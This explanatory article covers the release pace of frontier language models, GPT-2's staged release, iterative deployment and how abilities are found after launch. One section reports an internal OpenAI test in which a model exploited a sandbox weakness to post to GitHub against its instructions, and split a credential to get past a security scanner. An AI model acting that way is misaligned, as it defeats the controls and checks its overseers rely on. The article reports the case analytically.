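# Frequent releases of frontier language models and what is discovered about them after launch

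## What is iterative release, and what is the argument about it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learnt to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it, and can use this skill to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and release new versions every few weeks or months. Users and researchers keep finding abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards in models that are already in use. Critics of the pace therefore conclude that companies replace each generation of models before anyone has understood it.

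Critics object to iterative release, a loose name for putting out models one after another, or one model in stages, and learning along the way.

### How a model reaches the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a model is made in stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer pre-trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and manner. The developer may train it further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

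Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation, the structured testing of a model, until the results meet their specification. Some tests check for capabilities, which are things the model can do under at least some conditions, even if nobody has yet got it to do them. Others measure behaviour, which is what the model tends to do in use.

A model is one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Engineers call the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions a harness or scaffold. A customer can build a different harness from the one the developer tested, so the same model may behave quite differently for the customer than it did for the developer.

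Before releasing a new model, most developers go through a period of limited deployment, when they use it internally or give selected partners access. Release, or launch, is the day the public or paying customers get access. Some companies publish the model's weights (the numbers it learnt in training) so that anyone can download and run it, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

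After launch, the developer gathers feedback and often trains the model a little more, which is far cheaper than repeating pre-training. A product can therefore keep its name while the model behind it changes, and a model with a new name may be an old base model with new post-training. Eventually the developer retires the model by closing access to it. This works only for models on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

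### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Staged release means releasing one model in steps, by size, by group of users or by function, and watching for problems between the steps. The best-known case is GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learnt numbers) that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, citing worries about misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. The company kept the full model back and published a much smaller version.

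| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published a technical paper; withheld the training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Shared the two larger versions with partners; published sample outputs from all four |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report and a template agreement for sharing models |
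| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Older accounts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters, but OpenAI later explained in the notes to its code that these counts were wrong. The dates are more certain. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, confirms the month of each step, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the full release on the day it happened. The full release came 264 days after the first announcement.

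In February, before it had this schedule, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review noted that it adopted the term "staged release" in May. OpenAI said the purpose was to gain time to analyse risks and to use findings from the smaller versions when deciding about the larger ones.

Some of the findings were relevant to OpenAI's decision on whether to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI released the full model anyway, having found no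 strong evidence of actual misuse.

It is less clear how much control the delay gave OpenAI. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had published larger models. Staged release may also fail to reveal every use of a model, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) conceded while recommending outside audits during such releases.

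There is also no agreed length for a stage. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed staged release on a scale from fully closed to fully open systems, and estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A stage can also end earlier than planned. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

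### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing gradually stronger models and using lessons from each to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adopts it as a principle, arguing that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from theory, and that it gives society time to adapt.

The two practices differ in what developers can still change after a release. When OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 model, it had already trained the largest. Anything it learnt between February and November could affect when the full model came out and who got it first, but not how it was trained. Under iterative deployment, what developers learn from one model is supposed to inform the training of the next, so they must learn it before that training ends. A fast release schedule can therefore undermine iterative deployment, because the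 next model may be finished before anyone has learnt much from the last.

OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, of a kind that would make sense if very powerful AI were going to arrive in a single jump, and says that iterative deployment replaced this approach. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and is the second author of the 2019 account, accused the company of rewriting history, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his view, according to The Decoder, the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy. The 2019 account supports him well, since its declared aim was to learn from smaller models before acting on larger ones. But GPT-2 lacked the later part of the loop, in which the lessons go into building something new.

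### The argument in four steps

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Successors follow quickly.
2. Important facts about a model emerge only in use, over weeks or longer.
3. Understanding a model takes longer than the gap between releases.
4. So developers build on and deploy systems they do not understand.

Release dates are the obvious evidence for premise 1, but they can be misleading. If a company adjusts the same base model every month, the dates show a fast series of models, each with little that is new. This matters more than it used to, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. It would also count against the premise, or at least make it less important, if old models stayed in service long after their successors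 arrived, since people could go on studying them.

Published work supports premise 2. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and asked developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant information emerges after deployment. The 2026 survey describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

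The best evidence for the premise would be dated cases in which something important was discovered after launch that a reasonable effort beforehand would have missed. A flaw that a tester could have found in an afternoon is evidence only of too little testing. GPT-2's biases fall somewhere in between. Solaiman and colleagues report that these were not obvious before analysis, which involved collecting at least 100 outputs for each prompt and sorting them by hand. This took time and labour but did not require a public release. Developers also publish only part of what their testers catch before launch, so readers cannot tell from a long list of late discoveries what share of the important facts came late.

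Much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about what "understanding" means. If it means knowing how a model works inside, the premise is true at almost any release speed, because the inner workings of all these models remain poorly understood. Slower releases would change that only if somebody used the extra time to make progress on it. It is more useful to define understanding as knowing what a model can do, how it tends to behave in its main uses and how its safeguards fail. One can then compare the delay before serious findings appear with the gap between releases. Solaiman's estimate of weeks to years suggests that the delay is often longer than the gap.

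But the comparison assumes that researchers have to start over with each model, and they may not. When OpenAI repeated its bias tests on the two largest versions of GPT-2, it found no statistically significant differences in the number of biased outputs, except in the preference for English and other languages in Latin script. Much of what researchers knew about one version held for the other. However, these were two sizes of one model family, and OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. How far findings carry over is probably the largest open question in the argument.

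Step 4, the conclusion, holds only if the critics are right about that question. If most knowledge carries over, developers could release quickly and still understand each new model fairly well. Developers can also "build on" an older model literally, by post-training its base model again or training a new model on its outputs, and either could pass on a trait that nobody had noticed. Finding the same failing in several versions before anyone caught it would support the conclusion, while a record of faults found in one model and absent from the next would count against it. Someone could also accept the conclusion without wanting slower releases, if they think use is the quickest way to learn.

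### Four kinds of late discovery

News reports of a "revelation" about a model can refer to quite different events, and they do not all support the argument.

People sometimes discover a new capability after a model's release. In February 2019, OpenAI expected GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and better speech recognition. Its list did not include code completion, but by August a product called Deep TabNine was using GPT-2 for this, an ability that depended on further training on about two million software files. Finding such abilities requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. People sometimes call the abilities that remain undiscovered a capability overhang.

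People may already know that a model can behave in an unwanted way, but be surprised that it does so unasked or far more often than expected. Testers looking for the upper limit of a model's ability can miss such behaviour completely, because it may appear only in long sessions or in a small fraction of conversations.

A failed safeguard reveals a weakness in the protection around the model. Users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and the developer may have already known that the model had the dangerous knowledge. Launch itself affects how soon a safeguard fails, because that depends partly on how many people attack it and how hard they try.

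Finally, the developer may have known the fact all along and not published it. To outsiders this looks like any other late discovery, but it is evidence about disclosure and doesn't support premises 2 and 3. Slower releases wouldn't fix this unless the developer also published sooner.

An incident can belong to more than one of these kinds. If a model breaks out of the closed environment it is supposed to work in, the incident involves both a behaviour (the model's persistence) and a failed safeguard (the flaw that let it out).

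### Discoveries made before launch

That example is based on a real case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules of the public competition it was working on called for posting to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) and posted to GitHub. In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, which then split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces when it needed them. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further,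 and added a monitor that looks at the whole session. It then restored limited access.

This supports part of premise 2, because the behaviour came out in use and existing tests had missed it. But it was discovered before the model had public users, so OpenAI could stop everyone's access at once and change the model before selling it. After a launch, customers would have been relying on the product, and outsiders might have found the weakness first and exploited it. If the model's weights had been published, OpenAI could not have paused everyone's access.

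The boundary is not clear-cut. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. So an unreleased model had effects outside the company. OpenAI had also restored access several weeks before it published its account, so its staff had known of the problems for at least that long. The public had known of the model for about two months, as the system that disproved a conjecture in geometry.

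## How often do frontier models come out, and is the pace rising?

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 33 months later. It released several models in between, although writers on the pace of AI often use the 33-month gap as their slow baseline. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code, came out in August 2021. InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, became OpenAI's standard model in January 2022. OpenAI released updates in March and November of that year, and launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series.

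OpenAI's whole-number versions came after gaps of 33 months for GPT-4, 29 for GPT-5 and 13 for GPT-6. Counting every version, the company averaged one release every six or seven months between 2020 and 2023, and the average gap is now less than two months. By either count, OpenAI releases models much faster than it did in 2020, but it is harder to say how much faster, or whether the pace is still rising.

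### Releases in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main models from the three largest American developers and omits most of their smaller models. Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers: Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and, since June 2026, Fable. Most of the dates up to June 2026 come from a table kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The dates for October and November 2026 come from TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, which took them from the companies' announcements.

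| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Opus 4 (22 May) | GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun) | Gemini 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), Gemini 3 Flash (17 Dec) |
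| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep) | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 Sep) |
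| Oct–Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Carbon (10 Nov), Hydrogen (12 Nov), Neon (18 Nov) |

### What counts as a release

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's releases in the table are 45, 39, 21, 6 and 42 days apart, an average of 31. The gaps are 84 and 69 days for the Fable line alone, which tracks the company's most capable model. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) counted seven Opus models in roughly fifteen months up to Opus 5, which works out to one every 71 days. The most recent gaps in that line are 42, 57 and 60 days, so Opus releases sped up in the spring of 2026 and have since slowed a little.

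The date of a release can be unclear. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, under a voluntary White House review, and to everyone on 9 July, according to codingwithroby (2026), a newsletter for programmers. The first date is 64 days after GPT-5.5 and the second is 77. Partner access is limited deployment, so the later date is the release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in June and restored it on 1 July, so nobody outside the company could use the model for part of the 45 days before Opus 5 arrived.

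One launch can also contain several models. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 came in three versions. Sol is the most powerful, Luna is built for speed and Terra sits between them. Two names can refer to one model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted. Some updates never get a new name. Epoch AI lists versions of GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025 under the model's original date of 13 May 2024, so a count of named models would miss all three.

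Published counts vary widely as a result. Tunguz (2026), an investor who blogs about software, counts every model from the major labs and finds about 20 a month since November 2025. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts only the flagships of seven labs and finds 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases therefore fell from 38 days to 29, then 14, then about 8. But this gap shrinks when more of the seven labs start releasing models, even if no lab speeds up, and three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) had barely begun in 2023.

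Following the same companies over time is safer. A chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases that circulated widely in September 2026 put the gap between new models from either company at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. A Chinese report, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), made its own count for 2026 and got nearly the same result, with 14 flagships in 265 days, or one every 19 days. Commenting on the chart, Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque predicted a new model every day by early 2027.

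Later releases give his forecast only weak support. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. That is an average of one every three and a half days, compared with one every nine days from the same companies earlier in the year. However, four of the 12 belong to Google's Gemini 4 family, and OpenAI launched another two on a single day.

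SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted each company's releases separately and left out minor updates. By June 2026, Anthropic had roughly tripled its rate to six releases a year, and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate to five. DeepSeek's pace was steady, and Google's was flat until a burst that spring. The count has at least one mistake. It lists no frontier models from Meta since April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the other evidence.

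The best count here is by Sullivan (2026), a journalist writing for Fast Company, because he tried to separate new flagships from reworked ones. Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days between July and 22 September. OpenAI slowed from one every 46 days to one every 51. The time between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company.

In the table, OpenAI's last three gaps before Sullivan wrote were 77, 56 and 19 days, which matches the average of 51. The 19-day gap is between GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper Sol and Luna, and without those two the average would be about 67. Anthropic's average of 26 days depends more on which models are counted. Three Opus and Fable models followed Fable 5 in the 105 days to 22 September, or one every 35 days. An average of 26 requires a fourth model, which Sullivan probably included, since he counts eight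 Anthropic flagships for the year and only seven were Opus or Fable models.

Whether a model is "wholly new" is also a judgement. Sullivan puts xAI's Grok 4.7 in that category and Opus 5.5 outside it, but he had to rely largely on the companies' own descriptions. Later releases fit his finding. Fable 5.2 arrived 69 days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had shelved a GPT-6.1 Astra in between over safety concerns. It seems that the number of products is still rising, while the most capable models have come out at a fairly steady rate during 2026.

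### How long the best model stays ahead

Another way to measure the pace is by how long the best model stays the best. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In July 2026, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee counted the days between each model that set a new high score and the next model to beat it.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. From then through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. In a separate post, Tunguz (2026) gives a similar figure, an average of 41 days.

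This is a large change from 2023, but there is little sign that leads have kept getting shorter. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days from December 2024, and GPT-5 led for 61 days from August 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, was still leading when Lee published. If it led until GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, its lead lasted 77 days, longer than GPT-5's.

Many of the changes at the top were also tiny. Lee counted any model with a higher score as a new leader, and he notes that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if he had required a statistically significant difference. ProPakistani reported that Epoch announced in June that Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place, by 161 points to 160. By July Epoch had revised its scores and GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0, though each score had an uncertainty range of more than ten points.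 The order may change again because Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November.

The same index gives a rough test of whether more releases mean faster progress. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, the top score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, Epoch AI found. At that rate, seven weeks of progress is worth slightly less than two points. So over a period in which Segreto's count of flagships doubled and then nearly doubled again, the frontier advanced at a constant speed, and each new leader was on average only a small step above the last. (This depends on the index being a reasonable ruler. A point near the top of the scale may matter more in practice than a point lower down.)

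The small steps both weaken and support the critics' argument. They should make it easier to carry knowledge over from one model to the next, but they add up to 28 points over two years, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Why releases come so often

One likely cause is repeated post-training of the same base model. Anthropic released six models between June and November 2026, two of them only six days apart. If it had pre-trained each one from scratch, it would have had to run several pre-training runs at once. A company with enough chips could do that, but reworking a smaller number of base models is the simpler explanation. This is hard to confirm because developers rarely disclose which models share a base. Fable 5.2's knowledge extends to June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic must have trained it on newer data than it used for Fable 5. It could have done so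 by training an old base further or by building a new one.

There is better evidence for a second cause, which is that one large model leads to several smaller ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 together with "mini" and "nano" versions, added small versions of GPT-5.4 after 12 days, and followed GPT-6 Astra with Sol and Luna after 19 days. Sullivan describes Sol and Luna as faster, cheaper models that bring Astra's advances to everyday use. He thinks this makes the rate of product launches a less reliable guide to the speed of progress.

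Customers want the cheaper versions. Tunguz finds that 84% of the text on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, goes through models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of that text deliver about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. A developer that sold only its largest model would lose most of this business. But smaller versions can explain only part of the pace, because Anthropic's top tier, the Fable line, has had three releases in five months.

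The companies themselves most readily cite competition as the cause. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, though he attributed the burst partly to people returning from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). The leading companies' models are also very close in quality. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a chess-style rating based on human votes. With a 25-point gap, the stronger model would win only about 53 or 54 of every 100 comparisons. By August, companies further down the field had also closed the gap with the leaders, and SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was essentially level with GPT-5.6 Sol on another index,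 according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

Rivalry clearly affects when companies release models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in the human-vote ranking in November 2025. div's *From Code Red to Code Red* describes the "code red" memo that Altman sent his staff on 2 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days after the memo and only four weeks after GPT-5.1. A frontier model takes longer than nine days to build, so the memo can at most have brought forward a release that was nearly ready. Over longer periods, competition may persuade companies to start more projects, but this is hard to show. Competition alone also doesn't explain why only Anthropic sped up in the summer of 2026, when it and OpenAI faced the same rivals.

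The explanation based on the planned share sales has the same weakness. Both companies hope to list on the stock market within about a year. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Sullivan that each must convince investors that its spending has built something repeatable rather than a single success. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, a research firm, also thinks labs time their releases partly to shape investors' expectations. These are reasonable guesses by outsiders, but no internal document or former employee supports them. OpenAI does have reasons to worry about money. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), its finance chief has privately questioned whether it can pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grows faster. Yet its flagships came out slightly less often as the listing approached. Google and Meta, which listed long ago, have released 11 and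 7 models this year, by Amar Ujala's count.

The explanation with the largest implications is that AI now helps build its successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents worked fewer hours than the human researchers until June, but by mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each human working day. Some outside evidence comes from Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa's study of the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to their summary for Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

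Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, labs with this advantage should release models faster than the rest. He thought this was visible only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts found the same pattern in its data, but noted that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would also produce it.

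Releases since then have not supported the idea that AI's help would quicken the pace. OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in hours worked during the same period that its flagships came out more slowly. The gap between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company, and Epoch's straight trend line shows no acceleration. So far, AI's contribution is easier to see in how much code the labs write than in how often they release a better model. AI may be helping while the research gets harder, or its help may take another generation to affect release dates, since work on a model begins long before its launch.

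### How quickly customers switch

Frequent releases would matter less if people ignored most of them. Vercel, which hosts websites and software, has usage data on this from its AI Gateway, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index*, from May 2026, reported traffic of tens of trillions of tokens (pieces of text).

In its November report, Vercel put the "half-life" of a model at about six weeks. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch, then falls as teams move to newer ones. More than half of language model requests now go to models less than two months old, up from less than three in ten, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. In the month after a model's peak,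 three out of four teams that had used it switched to another.

Spending can shift to a new model very quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported that GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models two days after Vercel added it. Fable 5's share of total spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, before its successor arrived. More of the teams that cut back on Fable 5 moved to the cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

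These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and Clubic points out that the Gateway's main attraction is easy switching. A hospital or bank that has tested one model for months before using it will not switch this quickly. Even on the Gateway, 20% of paying teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2026, a year after it came out, so the half-life is a poor measure of how long a model stays in use. It is a decent measure of how quickly eager developers move their main work to a new model.

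Retirement dates are a better guide to how long models stay available. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to be retired at 14 months. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months and almost 20 months after their respective launches. AI Central cites research that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, but these four all lasted at least a year. By the time GPT-5 shuts down, OpenAI will have released GPT-5.1 through GPT-6.2. Customers and outside researchers will have had access to GPT-5 throughout, though they may not have kept studying it.

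## How do people find abilities that a model's maker did not know of?

During pre-training, a language model can develop any skill that helps it predict text, without anyone programming that skill individually or labeling it. When pre-training ends, the developer has a very large file of numbers and a measure of how well the model predicts text, but no list of what the model can do.

Developers can forecast a key measure of a new model's performance quite well. OpenAI predicted this score for GPT-4 from small models that together used about 0.1% as much computing, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023). Particular skills are much harder to forecast. One model may consistently fail at a task that another, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Bowman compares paying for a new model to "buying a mystery box". For example, OpenAI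 gave GPT-3 no explicit training in arithmetic, but the larger versions could do it (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*).

Researchers cannot list a model's abilities by inspecting the finished file, because they understand its inner workings too poorly. They have to test the model instead, and Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test every task a model might be good at. Each test also uses a particular wording, set of tools and amount of time. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still succeed when somebody later tries better conditions.

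### Four routes to a better result

The simplest way to find such abilities is to change the prompt, which is the text the model receives, while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. A user might include a few solved examples or ask the model to reason step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning works because the model produces text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far, so it can use the intermediate steps it has written as a record of partial results.

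People also find abilities by changing the harness, which can let the model look things up, run programs or keep notes while its parameters stay fixed. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests, tried GPT-6 Astra with a harness that let it write and run code while it played unfamiliar games. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat, and then modelled how the patrols moved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

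Users can also spend more computing on each answer. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose among them. This too leaves the parameters alone, but it needs some way of choosing, such as a majority vote or a second model that grades the answers. The gains can be large enough to make up for a smaller model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a technique for combining many attempts that brought Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, level with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini on some tests. (The second author is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.)

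Further training changes the model's parameters, so it's harder to tell whether the trainer found an ability or added one. If a few hundred examples are enough, the model could probably do most of the task already. Training GPT-2 to complete code took about two million software files, so the training seems more likely to have added that ability.

In practice, people combine these methods. A model may need a little training before it can use a tool well, and an agent that works for hours uses both a harness and a lot of computing power.

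### How much these methods add

Ten points gained on a maths test may not be worth the same as ten points gained on a reading test, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C. They estimated the amount, C′, needed to train a model that would reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

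Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so on these tests the tools improved results by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

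| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
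| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| A grader that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative as a group. Most are lower bounds, but they come from papers that introduced successful techniques, and researchers rarely publish the ones that didn't work. The gains are also often narrow. InstructGPT, the extreme case, improved enormously at what its developers trained it to do but not at all on many other tests.

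Many more people can afford to look for hidden abilities than can afford to build a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4. A technique that costs 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, which a small company or a university group could afford, and a new prompt costs almost nothing.

Davidson and colleagues also note that many techniques only start to work once a model is large enough. A model's successor can probably do whatever the model could, so a list of known abilities should stay mostly valid. A list of things the model cannot do goes out of date much faster, because a technique that failed on the old model may work on the new one, so people have to try it again with each release.

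### Why developers cannot try everything first

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better base model. They describe three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computing power per answer. Systems gain comes from harnesses, tools and training for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data, details of undisclosed software flaws or restricted laboratory equipment.

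Developers miss abilities in each group for a different reason. With inference gain the reason is mostly money, since a customer may be willing to spend far more on one problem than the developer could spend on each problem in a test. Developers can extrapolate from smaller amounts, and Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for this group. Systems gain depends on somebody having the right idea. In 2024 Google connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown software flaw. Other teams have since built their own systems for finding flaws, and once a good design is public anyone can copy it. Developers cannot test for asset gain at all unless the owner of the data or equipment cooperates.

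The size of asset gain is hard to know. Goemans and colleagues, citing Davidson and colleagues, suggest that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training computing. But in the 2023 list, gains of that size came from InstructGPT's human feedback and from carefully cleaned science texts combined with a majority vote over many answers. Neither involved secret or restricted material. The cleaned data alone gave a gain of more than 67-fold on maths.

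One objection is that the base model still sets the limit, since the most impressive harnesses run on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model still matters, but reply that cheap improvements let many more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best system gets no better. They also concede that most products built on frontier models, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, do not meaningfully extend what those models can do. Most customers are therefore unlikely to discover new abilities.

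### What people found in GPT-3, and when

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and in June it opened an API that let outside developers use the model in their own software. The paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, refers to the ability that made the model famous. If a user put a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, GPT-3 could continue the pattern without further training. According to Bowman, OpenAI appears to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training the model.

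A developer can spend a large sum training a model and learn only afterwards what it can do. But OpenAI discovered few-shot learning before release and announced it publicly, so it is not the kind of late discovery that concerns the critics.

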